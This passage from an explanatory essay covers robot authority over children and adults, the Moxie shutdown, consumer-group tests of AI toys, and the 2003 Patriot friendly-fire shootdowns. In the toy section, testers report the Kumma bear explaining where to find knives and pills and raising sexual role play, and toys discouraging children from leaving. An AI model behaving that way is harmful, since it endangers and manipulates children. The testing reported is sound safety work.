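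All the children came from one English primary school. No group did the task with other children, so the experiment cannot show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. The robots' size may also matter. Vollmer suggests in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that children may be more likely than adults to see such small robots as equals.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. They reply that robots usually belong to somebody and may exert that person's influence. This seems right, and it matters for childcare because a robot in the home has a parent's backing.

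The experiment measured conformity (going along with a group), not obedience (carrying out an order). None of the robots told a child to do anything, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The children also faced three robots that always agreed with each other, whereas a family would probably have only one. In Asch's research, a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity. Children who agree with three robots about a line might still refuse to go to bed when one robot tells them to.

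### Adults under a robot's orders

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), at the University of Manitoba, studied obedience more directly, though only in adults. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, they asked people to do tedious work and put pressure on them when they wanted to stop. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) describes the main task as changing the endings of hundreds of file names from "jpg" to "png". Either a 27-year-old man or a Nao robot called Jim was in charge. A session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant objected five times despite the prodding.

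In an experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86 per cent of participants instructed by a man worked to the end, compared with 46 per cent of those instructed by a robot. The experimenters had told everyone twice that they could quit at any time. Some participants argued with the robot and then reluctantly obeyed it.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of being a robot. The man was an adult in a lab coat, while the robot was small and childlike. Its replies were less varied, and it needed pauses for "thinking" because a hidden person in the next room was controlling it. The participants also believed they were helping the engineering department test an advanced robot, so some of those who carried on may have been obeying the researchers. Cormier and colleagues noted that people might transfer the robot's authority to a human,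 or assume it was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd.

Later experiments addressed some of these problems. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, again found that about half of the participants continued after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect on obedience from the robot's body, or from whether it seemed autonomous or participants knew it was remote-controlled. They suggest that whether people see the robot as having authority may matter more. But in a study that Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes, a Pepper robot in a position of authority persuaded only about 25 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women.

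Adults in the line experiment ignored the opinions of three Naos, yet nearly half of the adults in the Manitoba experiment obeyed a single one. The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but they suggest that adults who resist a robot's opinion may still obey its orders. The children's conformity does not show how many of them would obey. They might obey more often than adults because they are used to following orders and cannot easily leave, or less often because many six-year-olds ignore instructions even from their parents.

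### An order to stay in the room

Suppose Leo, who is six, is playing in his bedroom on the fourth floor. His mother, Sara, goes down to the shop for ten minutes and sets the family's robot to keep him in his room until she returns. On the way back she gets stuck in the lift, where her phone has no signal. A pan she left on the cooker begins to burn and the smoke alarm goes off. Leo opens his door, but the robot tells him to stay in his room. He obeys, and breathes in a lot of smoke before a neighbour gets him out.

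The robot's authority depends on where the order came from. If Sara chose the order, the robot was passing on her instruction, much as a note on the door would. The manufacturer may instead have set the robot to call children back by default whenever no adult is at home. The manufacturer has no authority over Leo, and if Sara didn't know about this setting, it is hard to argue that she gave the robot her authority. Or the software may have produced the order itself after detecting smoke in the hall. Then neither Sara nor an engineer chose those words for that situation, as in Andreas Matthias's examples of learning machines.

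Parents often delegate authority to others, such as grandparents, teachers and teenage babysitters. In England and Wales, the Children Act 1989 lets a parent arrange for "one or more persons" to meet some or all of the parent's responsibility for a child. The parent cannot transfer the responsibility itself and remains liable for failing to meet it. A robot is not a person, so a parent can use one to help but cannot appoint it as a substitute.

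There is a good reason for this distinction. When Sara asks a babysitter to keep Leo in his room, she relies on him to understand why and to see when the order no longer makes sense, so she does not need to add "unless there is a fire". The babysitter can also justify his conduct afterwards, which Seumas Miller argues a robot cannot do. Sara can leave the robot to deliver an order, but not to judge whether it still applies, so nobody was making that judgement while she was in the lift.

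A parent also cannot delegate more authority than she has. Sara may tell Leo to stay in his room for ten minutes, but she may not shut him in there all day, so her robot may not either.

| Question | Leo's case |
|---|---|
| Who could give the robot orders? | Sara, through its settings; the manufacturer, through defaults and updates |
| Who could stop it? | Sara, until she lost her signal; then only Leo, if he knew how to switch it off |
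| Who set its limits? | The manufacturer, which decided how it responds to an alarm, and Sara, within the choices she was given |
| Who should answer for the harm? | Sara for leaving Leo alone with a pan on the cooker; the manufacturer if it failed to plan for an obvious emergency |

An exception for smoke alarms would help when a robot has told a child to stay in a room, but staying behind a closed door is sometimes right in a fire. It would be safer for the robot to refuse to look after a child unless it can reach a responsible adult nearby, and to call a second adult or the emergency services as soon as it loses contact with the first. The manufacturer should also make sure that the robot cannot block or lock the door, so that the child can still leave if the order is wrong.

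Bryson would presumably hold Sara liable, because she left a young child with the robot despite a warning on its packaging. That is fair, but the manufacturer is also to blame, because it designed a robot that gives children orders and could easily have foreseen that some parents would go out. A disclaimer on the box protects Leo no better than Tesla's manual protected the bystanders in Key Largo. The manufacturer would be more to blame if its advertising had led Sara to overestimate what the robot could do, which is one of the Sharkeys' main concerns.

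British neglect law does not require proof that a child came to harm. The Sharkeys cite a case in which two parents left their 16-month-old child alone while they went to work, about three times and for up to three hours each time. The court found no evidence of physical harm, but the parents received two-year prison sentences. The Sharkeys think it would have been difficult to prove neglect if a robot had been monitoring the child and the parents could have returned within a couple of minutes. They expect that courts will have to decide how far away a parent may go. As robots get better at preventing physical injury, parents may be able to leave their children for longer without breaking the law. Emotional harm will be much harder to prove, because a child may have emotional problems for many other reasons.

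## Moxie and AI toys: manufacturers, parents and lawmakers

Parents who buy a talking toy for their child depend on the company that runs its software, which determines what the toy can do. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children aged five to ten, would probably stop working within days. In November 2025 a consumer group reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma would discuss sexual practices in detail.

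### Why Moxie stopped working

Moxie cost about $800. The language models that produced its side of a conversation ran on remote servers, as did KidFilter, a safety check, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*. Embodied had earlier said that 90 per cent of the processing took place on the robot, as IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported. Even if that was still true in 2024, Moxie would be of little use as a companion if it could process camera images but not form a reply.

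Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that an investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. The company offered no refunds, but if it sold its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Parents who had borrowed to buy the robot had to contact their lender. Repairs, warranties and the parents' app would all end. The company supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Its terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice, so it described the few days' warning as a courtesy.

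People can normally keep using a toy after its maker goes out of business. After the closure of Moxie's maker, owners could keep the robot, sell it or throw it away, but they could not make it talk. They had lacked some control even before then. Parents could withdraw consent to the collection of their child's data, but Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* points out that doing so would have made the robot inoperable.

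### What OpenMoxie restored

Embodied at first told parents that nobody could reproduce its cloud services on a home computer. Later that month it announced OpenMoxie, free software that does much of the servers' work on a home computer. Embodied said in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by 30 January and that each robot had to download an update before then. A family that wasn't using its Moxie that month could easily have missed the update.

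OpenMoxie brought back the daily missions, the reading and an exercise activity, but not some newer activities, such as Story Maker, according to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the code. A parent has to install the software by typing commands and pay for an OpenAI account, which the software uses to turn the child's speech into text and generate replies. The parent can then set Moxie's schedule, remove activities the child dislikes and write new conversations.

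Parents who managed the installation gained control over Moxie's behaviour, but they also took on work that Embodied had done. The company promised no support or security fixes and made owners responsible for using the software lawfully. The instructions list no replacement for KidFilter, so parents may have to make sure themselves that a general-purpose language model is suitable for a five-year-old. They also still depend on an outside company, because OpenAI can change its models or prices.

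A new company, Moxie Robots, later acquired the rights and began reactivating old robots for $39 a month. It received none of the money that families had paid Embodied and accepts no liability for Embodied's promises. It did not receive the families' data either, so a reactivated Moxie has no record of the child. That protects privacy, but it may upset a child who missed Moxie as a friend.

### Testing the teddy bear

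U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys to test for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One could not stay connected to the internet. The others were Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels. The testers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex and drugs, tried to end conversations with them, and checked their privacy features and parental controls.

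In short conversations, all three toys mostly avoided adult topics. But Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

Kumma's safeguards failed badly in longer conversations. After a tester mentioned "kink", the bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour, it described sexual positions and brought up teacher-student and parent-child role play.

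The tests do not show how often a child would hear such things, because the testers were adults who pursued these subjects deliberately and the toys' answers varied from one conversation to the next. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, but a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are, and Kumma introduced several of the sexual topics by itself.

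Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. When one tester told Miko 3 that he wanted to play with his friends, the toy started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether its designers intended this.

### What each party could see and stop

OpenAI supplied Kumma's default model and could cut off FoloToy's access. It told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations of its policies, which require businesses using its models to keep minors safe. But OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, and it is hard to see why the same technology should be suitable for a three-year-old in another company's toy bear. PIRG later tested how AI companies screen new developers. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", while Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models.

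FoloToy chose the default model, and it could add safety rules to all its toys through its cloud system or stop selling them. Murray and colleagues found no privacy terms for the toy, so parents could not know what the company recorded or who received it.

A parent could choose a different AI model on FoloToy's website and write the bear's opening line, but she could not read what the bear had said to her child. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the dashboard did not appear to offer any monitoring. Curio gave parents full transcripts. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour, and the app's paid time limits did not apply to the robot. None of the three toys could alert a parent to a worrying conversation or let her switch the toy off remotely.

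The child had to hold down a button in Kumma's paw to speak, so she could easily stop talking to it. Curio's rocket listened whenever it was on. Only the child was certain to hear Kumma's answers, and she was the person least able to judge them. The experiment with three small robots and a line suggests that children may go along with a machine even when it is plainly wrong.

### Off sale for about a week

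OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, and FoloToy took Kumma off the market. Sales resumed in late November 2025 after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review". Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's website again let customers choose OpenAI models, this time two versions of the newer GPT-5.1.

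OpenAI had therefore probably restored access, but neither company confirmed this to Landymore, and FoloToy's website gave conflicting information. According to Gizmodo's *AI teddy bear that talked fetishes and knives is back*, the site described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* cites a statement there that Kumma used Coze, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. A parent could not easily have found out whose model her child was talking to. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks.

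OpenAI acted faster than any regulator could have, but only after a consumer group had tested the toy. OpenAI also had limited power over FoloToy, because the company's bear could already run on a competitor's model.

| | Moxie | Kumma |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give it orders? | The child; parents, through an app; Embodied, through updates | The child; parents, through a website; FoloToy, through its cloud system |
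| Who could stop it? | The family, by switching it off; Embodied, by closing its servers | The family, by switching it off; FoloToy; OpenAI, while the bear used its models |
| Who set its limits? | Embodied | FoloToy, under OpenAI's usage policies |
| Who answered afterwards? | Embodied, with an explanation and an apology but no refunds | FoloToy, with a safety review and about a week of lost sales |

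### How lawmakers responded

California has gone furthest. Senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots, which his office said would allow time to develop safety rules (*California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe from Dangerous AI*). The bill originally covered toys for children under 18, but legislators lowered the age to 16. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 on 31 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026), and the governor approved it on 10 September (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 867*, 2026).

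The ban lasts until 1 January 2031, according to *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16* (Kantra, 2026), and had not taken effect by early December 2026. Because it covers manufacture and sale, families can presumably keep the toys they already have. It would probably stop Moxie Robots from selling new robots for young children in California, but it is less clear whether the company could keep charging customers for robots they already own.

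Federal action has mostly been inquiries and letters. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The next month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbot companions for minors. Senators also wrote to toy companies in December 2025 and to the FTC in March 2026. A federal privacy law already requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data, but testers could use Kumma without being asked for that consent.

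The European Union adopted a new toy safety regulation in November 2025 that will apply from August 2030. Manufacturers will have to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including any risk that a digital toy poses to children's mental health. The EU's AI Act already prohibits AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. That prohibition might cover a toy bear that explains bondage, but significant harm would be harder to prove for a robot that makes a child feel guilty about leaving.

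### Ban them, test them or let parents decide

The case for a ban is that companies are selling the toys before anyone knows how they affect young children, who can easily do without them. Developmental psychologists worry that the toys could interfere with how children bond with their carers or learn to converse. If that is right, the damage may appear only years later, when a company can no longer correct it with an update.

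Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, objects in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that a ban would not produce the missing research, so California could have no more evidence in 2031 than it has now. This is a serious objection to a ban alone, but California could pay for studies during the pause, and researchers can study children in places where the toys remain on sale. Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works, because FoloToy withdrew Kumma after PIRG exposed it. But PIRG tested only four toys, while Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) found more than 2,000 results for "AI toys" on Amazon.

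Safety standards would let companies sell toys that pass independent tests. American toys already have to meet such standards for lead, magnets and small parts, so parents are not expected to test the paint themselves. Chatbots are harder to test because they do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a toy says something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000. A laboratory that holds 100 conversations with it has about a 90 per cent chance of hearing nothing wrong. If 10,000 children then talk to it once a day, about ten of them will hear something dangerous every day. The manufacturer may also change the model after the test, as FoloToy could.

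Standards can deal with part of this problem by requiring longer tests and a new test whenever the model changes. They can also cover features that behave predictably, since a laboratory can easily check whether a time limit works, whether the toy records only while someone holds a button, and whether parents can read the transcripts.

Leaving the choice to parents respects their authority and the differences between families. All three toys answered questions about God, for example, which some parents would welcome and others would not. A parent may also know that her shy child talks more easily to a robot than to a classmate. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 49 per cent of 1,004 parents of young children had bought such toys or were considering them.

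But parents need accurate information to choose well, and the toys often did not provide it. A mother who relied on Miko's weekly report would have greatly underestimated how much her child used the robot. Her authority over her child also does not entitle a company to sell her an unsafe toy.

Common Sense Media advises avoiding these toys for children under five and being extremely cautious with them up to age 12, according to WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media*. Lawmakers could draw a similar line. A ban is easiest to defend for the youngest children, who cannot tell a parent clearly what a toy has said. For older children, tested toys with working parental controls seem a reasonable compromise, especially since many children that age can already use a chatbot on a tablet, which a toy ban would not affect.

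### A duty to keep a companion running

None of these approaches would have helped Moxie's owners, who lost a robot they were happy with. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose rules that might have. They would classify robots and AI agents by how deeply they engage in four areas: computing, physical action, social relationships and independent thinking. The three classes carry different duties:

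| Class | Example | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | A factory robot arm | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | A companion robot or AI tutor | Duties of care, transparency and minimum standards for continuity of service |
| CPST-Integrated Agents (for cyber, physical, social and thinking) | A future system that sets its own long-term goals | A limited form of legal personhood |

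Moxie would almost certainly be a Socially-Aware Interactor, a type of robot that Ning and Ding would give some protection against arbitrary deactivation. They argue that this would protect the person who relies on the robot, who is harmed when a company shuts it down for business reasons. They do not claim that the robot itself would suffer.

Ning and Ding classify a machine by the relationships people form with it, so a manufacturer could not escape its duties by calling a companion a toy. This is an advantage over rules based on intended use. But one child may love her Moxie while another ignores it, and nobody can measure either relationship before the robot is on sale. Ning and Ding acknowledge that researchers have not yet validated the measurements and that companies might design products to stay in a lower class. Giving the robot rights also seems unnecessary, since a law could give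 the family a right to notice, software and a refund.

A continuity duty would need an exception for safety. OpenAI was right to cut off FoloToy quickly, even if some children were fond of their bears. The duty would also have to cover suppliers, because a toy manufacturer cannot keep its promise if the company that provides the model withdraws it for commercial reasons.

Ning and Ding do not explain who would pay if the manufacturer failed. A bankrupt company cannot pay its engineers or its server bills. Fining it would mostly take money from its creditors, who may include parents waiting for refunds. A duty that begins when the money has run out is nearly worthless, so lawmakers would have to make companies prepare while they are still solvent.

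One way to keep robots running after their manufacturer fails is to set money aside for each one sold, in a trust that creditors cannot touch. If keeping a Moxie running cost $10 a month, six months of service would cost $60, or 7.5 per cent of its $800 price. That would give a family time to find an alternative or let the child say goodbye. It would also make the robot more expensive and might deter small companies from entering the market, but a company that cannot afford six months of service should perhaps not sell companions to five-year-olds.

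Manufacturers could also deposit working software with an independent body, which would release it if the company closed. Embodied voluntarily released OpenMoxie, but had to produce it during the company's last weeks, and it was too technical for many families. The independent body could check in advance that an ordinary parent can install the software. If parents kept their own copy of the robot's memories, a new operator could restore them without Embodied having to pass on anyone's data.

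No such arrangement can guarantee that a companion will last as long as a child wants it, and the law does not require that of people either. A nanny may resign, but she normally has to give notice and can tell the child herself why she is leaving.

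## The Patriot missile battery in 2003: supervising an automatic weapon

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Unlike the Uber test driver in Tempe, who missed a danger because she was not watching the road, the Patriot crews were watching their screens, which showed enemy missiles that did not exist.

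### How a battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar tracks an object, and the software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification depends on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it replies to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq had an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

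In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few chances for operators to influence an engagement. He is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

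One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it therefore issued guidance against using automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception. By Hawley's account, the Army had more confidence in automatic mode after that war than the evidence justified.

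### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

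The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

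The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad. They covered the types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent happened to match them. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their exercises had not focused on recognising false alarms.

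The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that the machine was working without a crew.

The inquiry's summary states that the crew launched the missile but does not specify which mode they were using. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the operation of Patriot batteries during the war as "largely automatic". The mode affects whether someone authorised the launch or failed to stop it, but in either case the crew had a minute to question the symbol on their screen.

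### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, some units kept their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to take a second look.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot operators saw what they took for a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Electromagnetic interference had created the track, and there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft instead, and the interceptor hit it, killing him.

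The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and the command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered two launches. Hawley calls the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", so both accounts may refer to the same order. If Hawley is right about what the director intended, the new precaution meant that an order for routine preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

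Central Command also found that the operators grew more confident as their reports agreed. However, *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. If that caused the false track, the second battery's report resulted from the same fault as the first and did not independently confirm it.

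### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion. Friendly aircraft therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements, as Hawley reports in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents out of twelve, or 25 per cent, because he includes an American F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot battery, injuring nobody, after its radar locked on to his aircraft.

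Both percentages are high because there were so few enemy missiles that two errors made up a large share of the launches. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still hit two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The percentages do not mean that the software misread a fifth or a quarter of the aircraft it saw. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, by the Defense Science Board's count, and Patriot shot down about one for every 20,000 flights.

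The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight certain interceptions and one probable one. It thought largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Crews in Iraq had more reason to doubt a missile symbol than they would have had during a barrage, but their training did not prepare them to make that distinction.

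### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It differs from the complacency that made the Uber test driver look away, because a person can watch a screen closely and still trust it too much. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about both and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

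Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory identified two main contributors to the shootdowns, automation bias among the crews and what it called "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left people the kind of monitoring work that Lisanne Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

The term "bias" can suggest that the crews reasoned badly, which seems especially unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. The Army had taught them to trust the software, and without the Mode 1 codes or a direct link to headquarters they had little to check it against. If the threat had been real, waiting might have killed them. In the F/A-18 case, a Navy commander wrote in a letter, which Raytheon later cited in court, that an airborne radar plane was correctly tracking White as friendly. But the military had not integrated Patriot with that plane's system.

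The Patriot crews believed a machine that was wrong, but more scepticism would not prevent every mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, operators had to compare successive readings themselves during combat.

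The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It also added similar incidents to training and taught crews how to question a classification. These changes are useful, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before and that crews moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

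Air defences still hit friendly aircraft. According to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026.

### From the crew to the manufacturer

The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the Tornado's loss. That is true, but it does not settle which of the people behind the various causes should have answered for them.

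American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After White's death, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, himself a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post he did not hold the young operators responsible.

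The operators therefore did not fully become a moral crumple zone, although the recommended reprimand came close to making them one. The investigators were right to be lenient with crews who had followed their training, but this leniency did not lead anyone to punish the people who had trained and equipped them.

Commanders had more time to prevent the shootdowns. The British inquiry found that planners could have routed returning aircraft differently if they had taken the Patriots' firing arcs into account. Command of the batteries was also divided. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This quickly and effectively prevented further mistakes. No more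 missiles came, but if one had, the batteries might not have been able to stop it in time.

The Army's procurement officials had known about some of the problems for years. Exercises had shown that Mode 4 identification worked poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that everything that happened had been predicted in the paper.

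Ding blames the way the Army bought Patriot's software, which Raytheon had won a contract to modernise in 1985. Under a "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements first, the contractor builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Ding contrasts this explanation with two others: that accidents are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems, and that well-run organisations can prevent them. His explanation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, since he accepts that the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. It is still incomplete for the Tornado, because earlier advice from soldiers might have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles but would not have repaired the transponder or delivered the missing radio equipment.

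White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon on behalf of his estate and their three children, alleging that the company knew Patriot could misidentify friendly aircraft. American law protects a military contractor from liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Raytheon argued that the Army had known and accepted Patriot's limits, and that its operators could have prevented White's death.

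The Secretary of the Army then claimed that evidence about the identification software and the rules of engagement was a state secret. In his *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2008), Judge Richard Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. The court therefore never decided whether Patriot was defective or whether Raytheon was right to blame the Army.

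| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give the battery orders? | The crew, within rules of engagement; headquarters, over a weak radio link | The tactical director; higher air-defence commanders |
| Who could stop it? | The crew, for about a minute before launch and then while the missile was in flight | The tactical director and crews, if they recognised the false track in time |
| Who set its limits? | Raytheon and the Army, through the software; commanders, through the rules | The same parties; commanders had added the standby rule |
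| Who answered afterwards? | Both governments, with explanations; nobody faced discipline | Central Command, with an explanation; nobody faced discipline, and the court dismissed the suit against Raytheon |

### Measuring the human share

Governments often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much that human contributes. They measure the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once the machine's contribution is known, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

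human share = H(outcome, given the machine's contribution) ÷ H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a guaranteed outcome has an entropy of 0.

Suppose the software recommends firing in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half. The crew reverses 10 per cent of each kind of recommendation, independently of the software. The weapon still fires half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 90 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, which makes the crew's share 0.47. Other rates of reversal give these results:

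| Recommendations the crew reverses | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

A crew that approves everything has no share by this measure, even if the weapon cannot fire without its approval, so the measure is useful for identifying supervision that exists only on paper. But a crew that decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, because arbitrary reversals raise the score as much as wise ones. A crew that reverses everything gets zero, because its decisions can be predicted perfectly from the software's.

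This objection rules out using the score as a target. If an army required a share of at least 0.4, a crew could comply by ignoring one recommendation in ten at random. The objection is weaker against the model itself, because Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal influence rather than good judgement. An army could use the score and separately measure how often the crew's reversals were correct.

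The score is also an average over many future decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure of responsibility for a single event, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a person's choice made a difference. If holding fire would have saved the Tornado, N was zero and the Patriot crew's responsibility for the shootdown was 1. The crew's average share would still be close to zero if it nearly always followed the software. An investigator looking back at the launch can therefore be right that the crew's decision was crucial, even if the crew rarely changes what the system does. This helps to explain why operators are blamed for systems they hardly influence.

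The two researchers later tested the model in laboratory experiments where people classified items with the help of automated aids of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured influence on the results and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better aid, and so took on more responsibility than they should have. The Patriot crews relied too much on their software, perhaps because the Army had trained them to trust it and they had only about a minute to decide. The model leaves out time pressure, so it may overestimate how much a crew could contribute in combat.

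### Respect for the people in the aircraft

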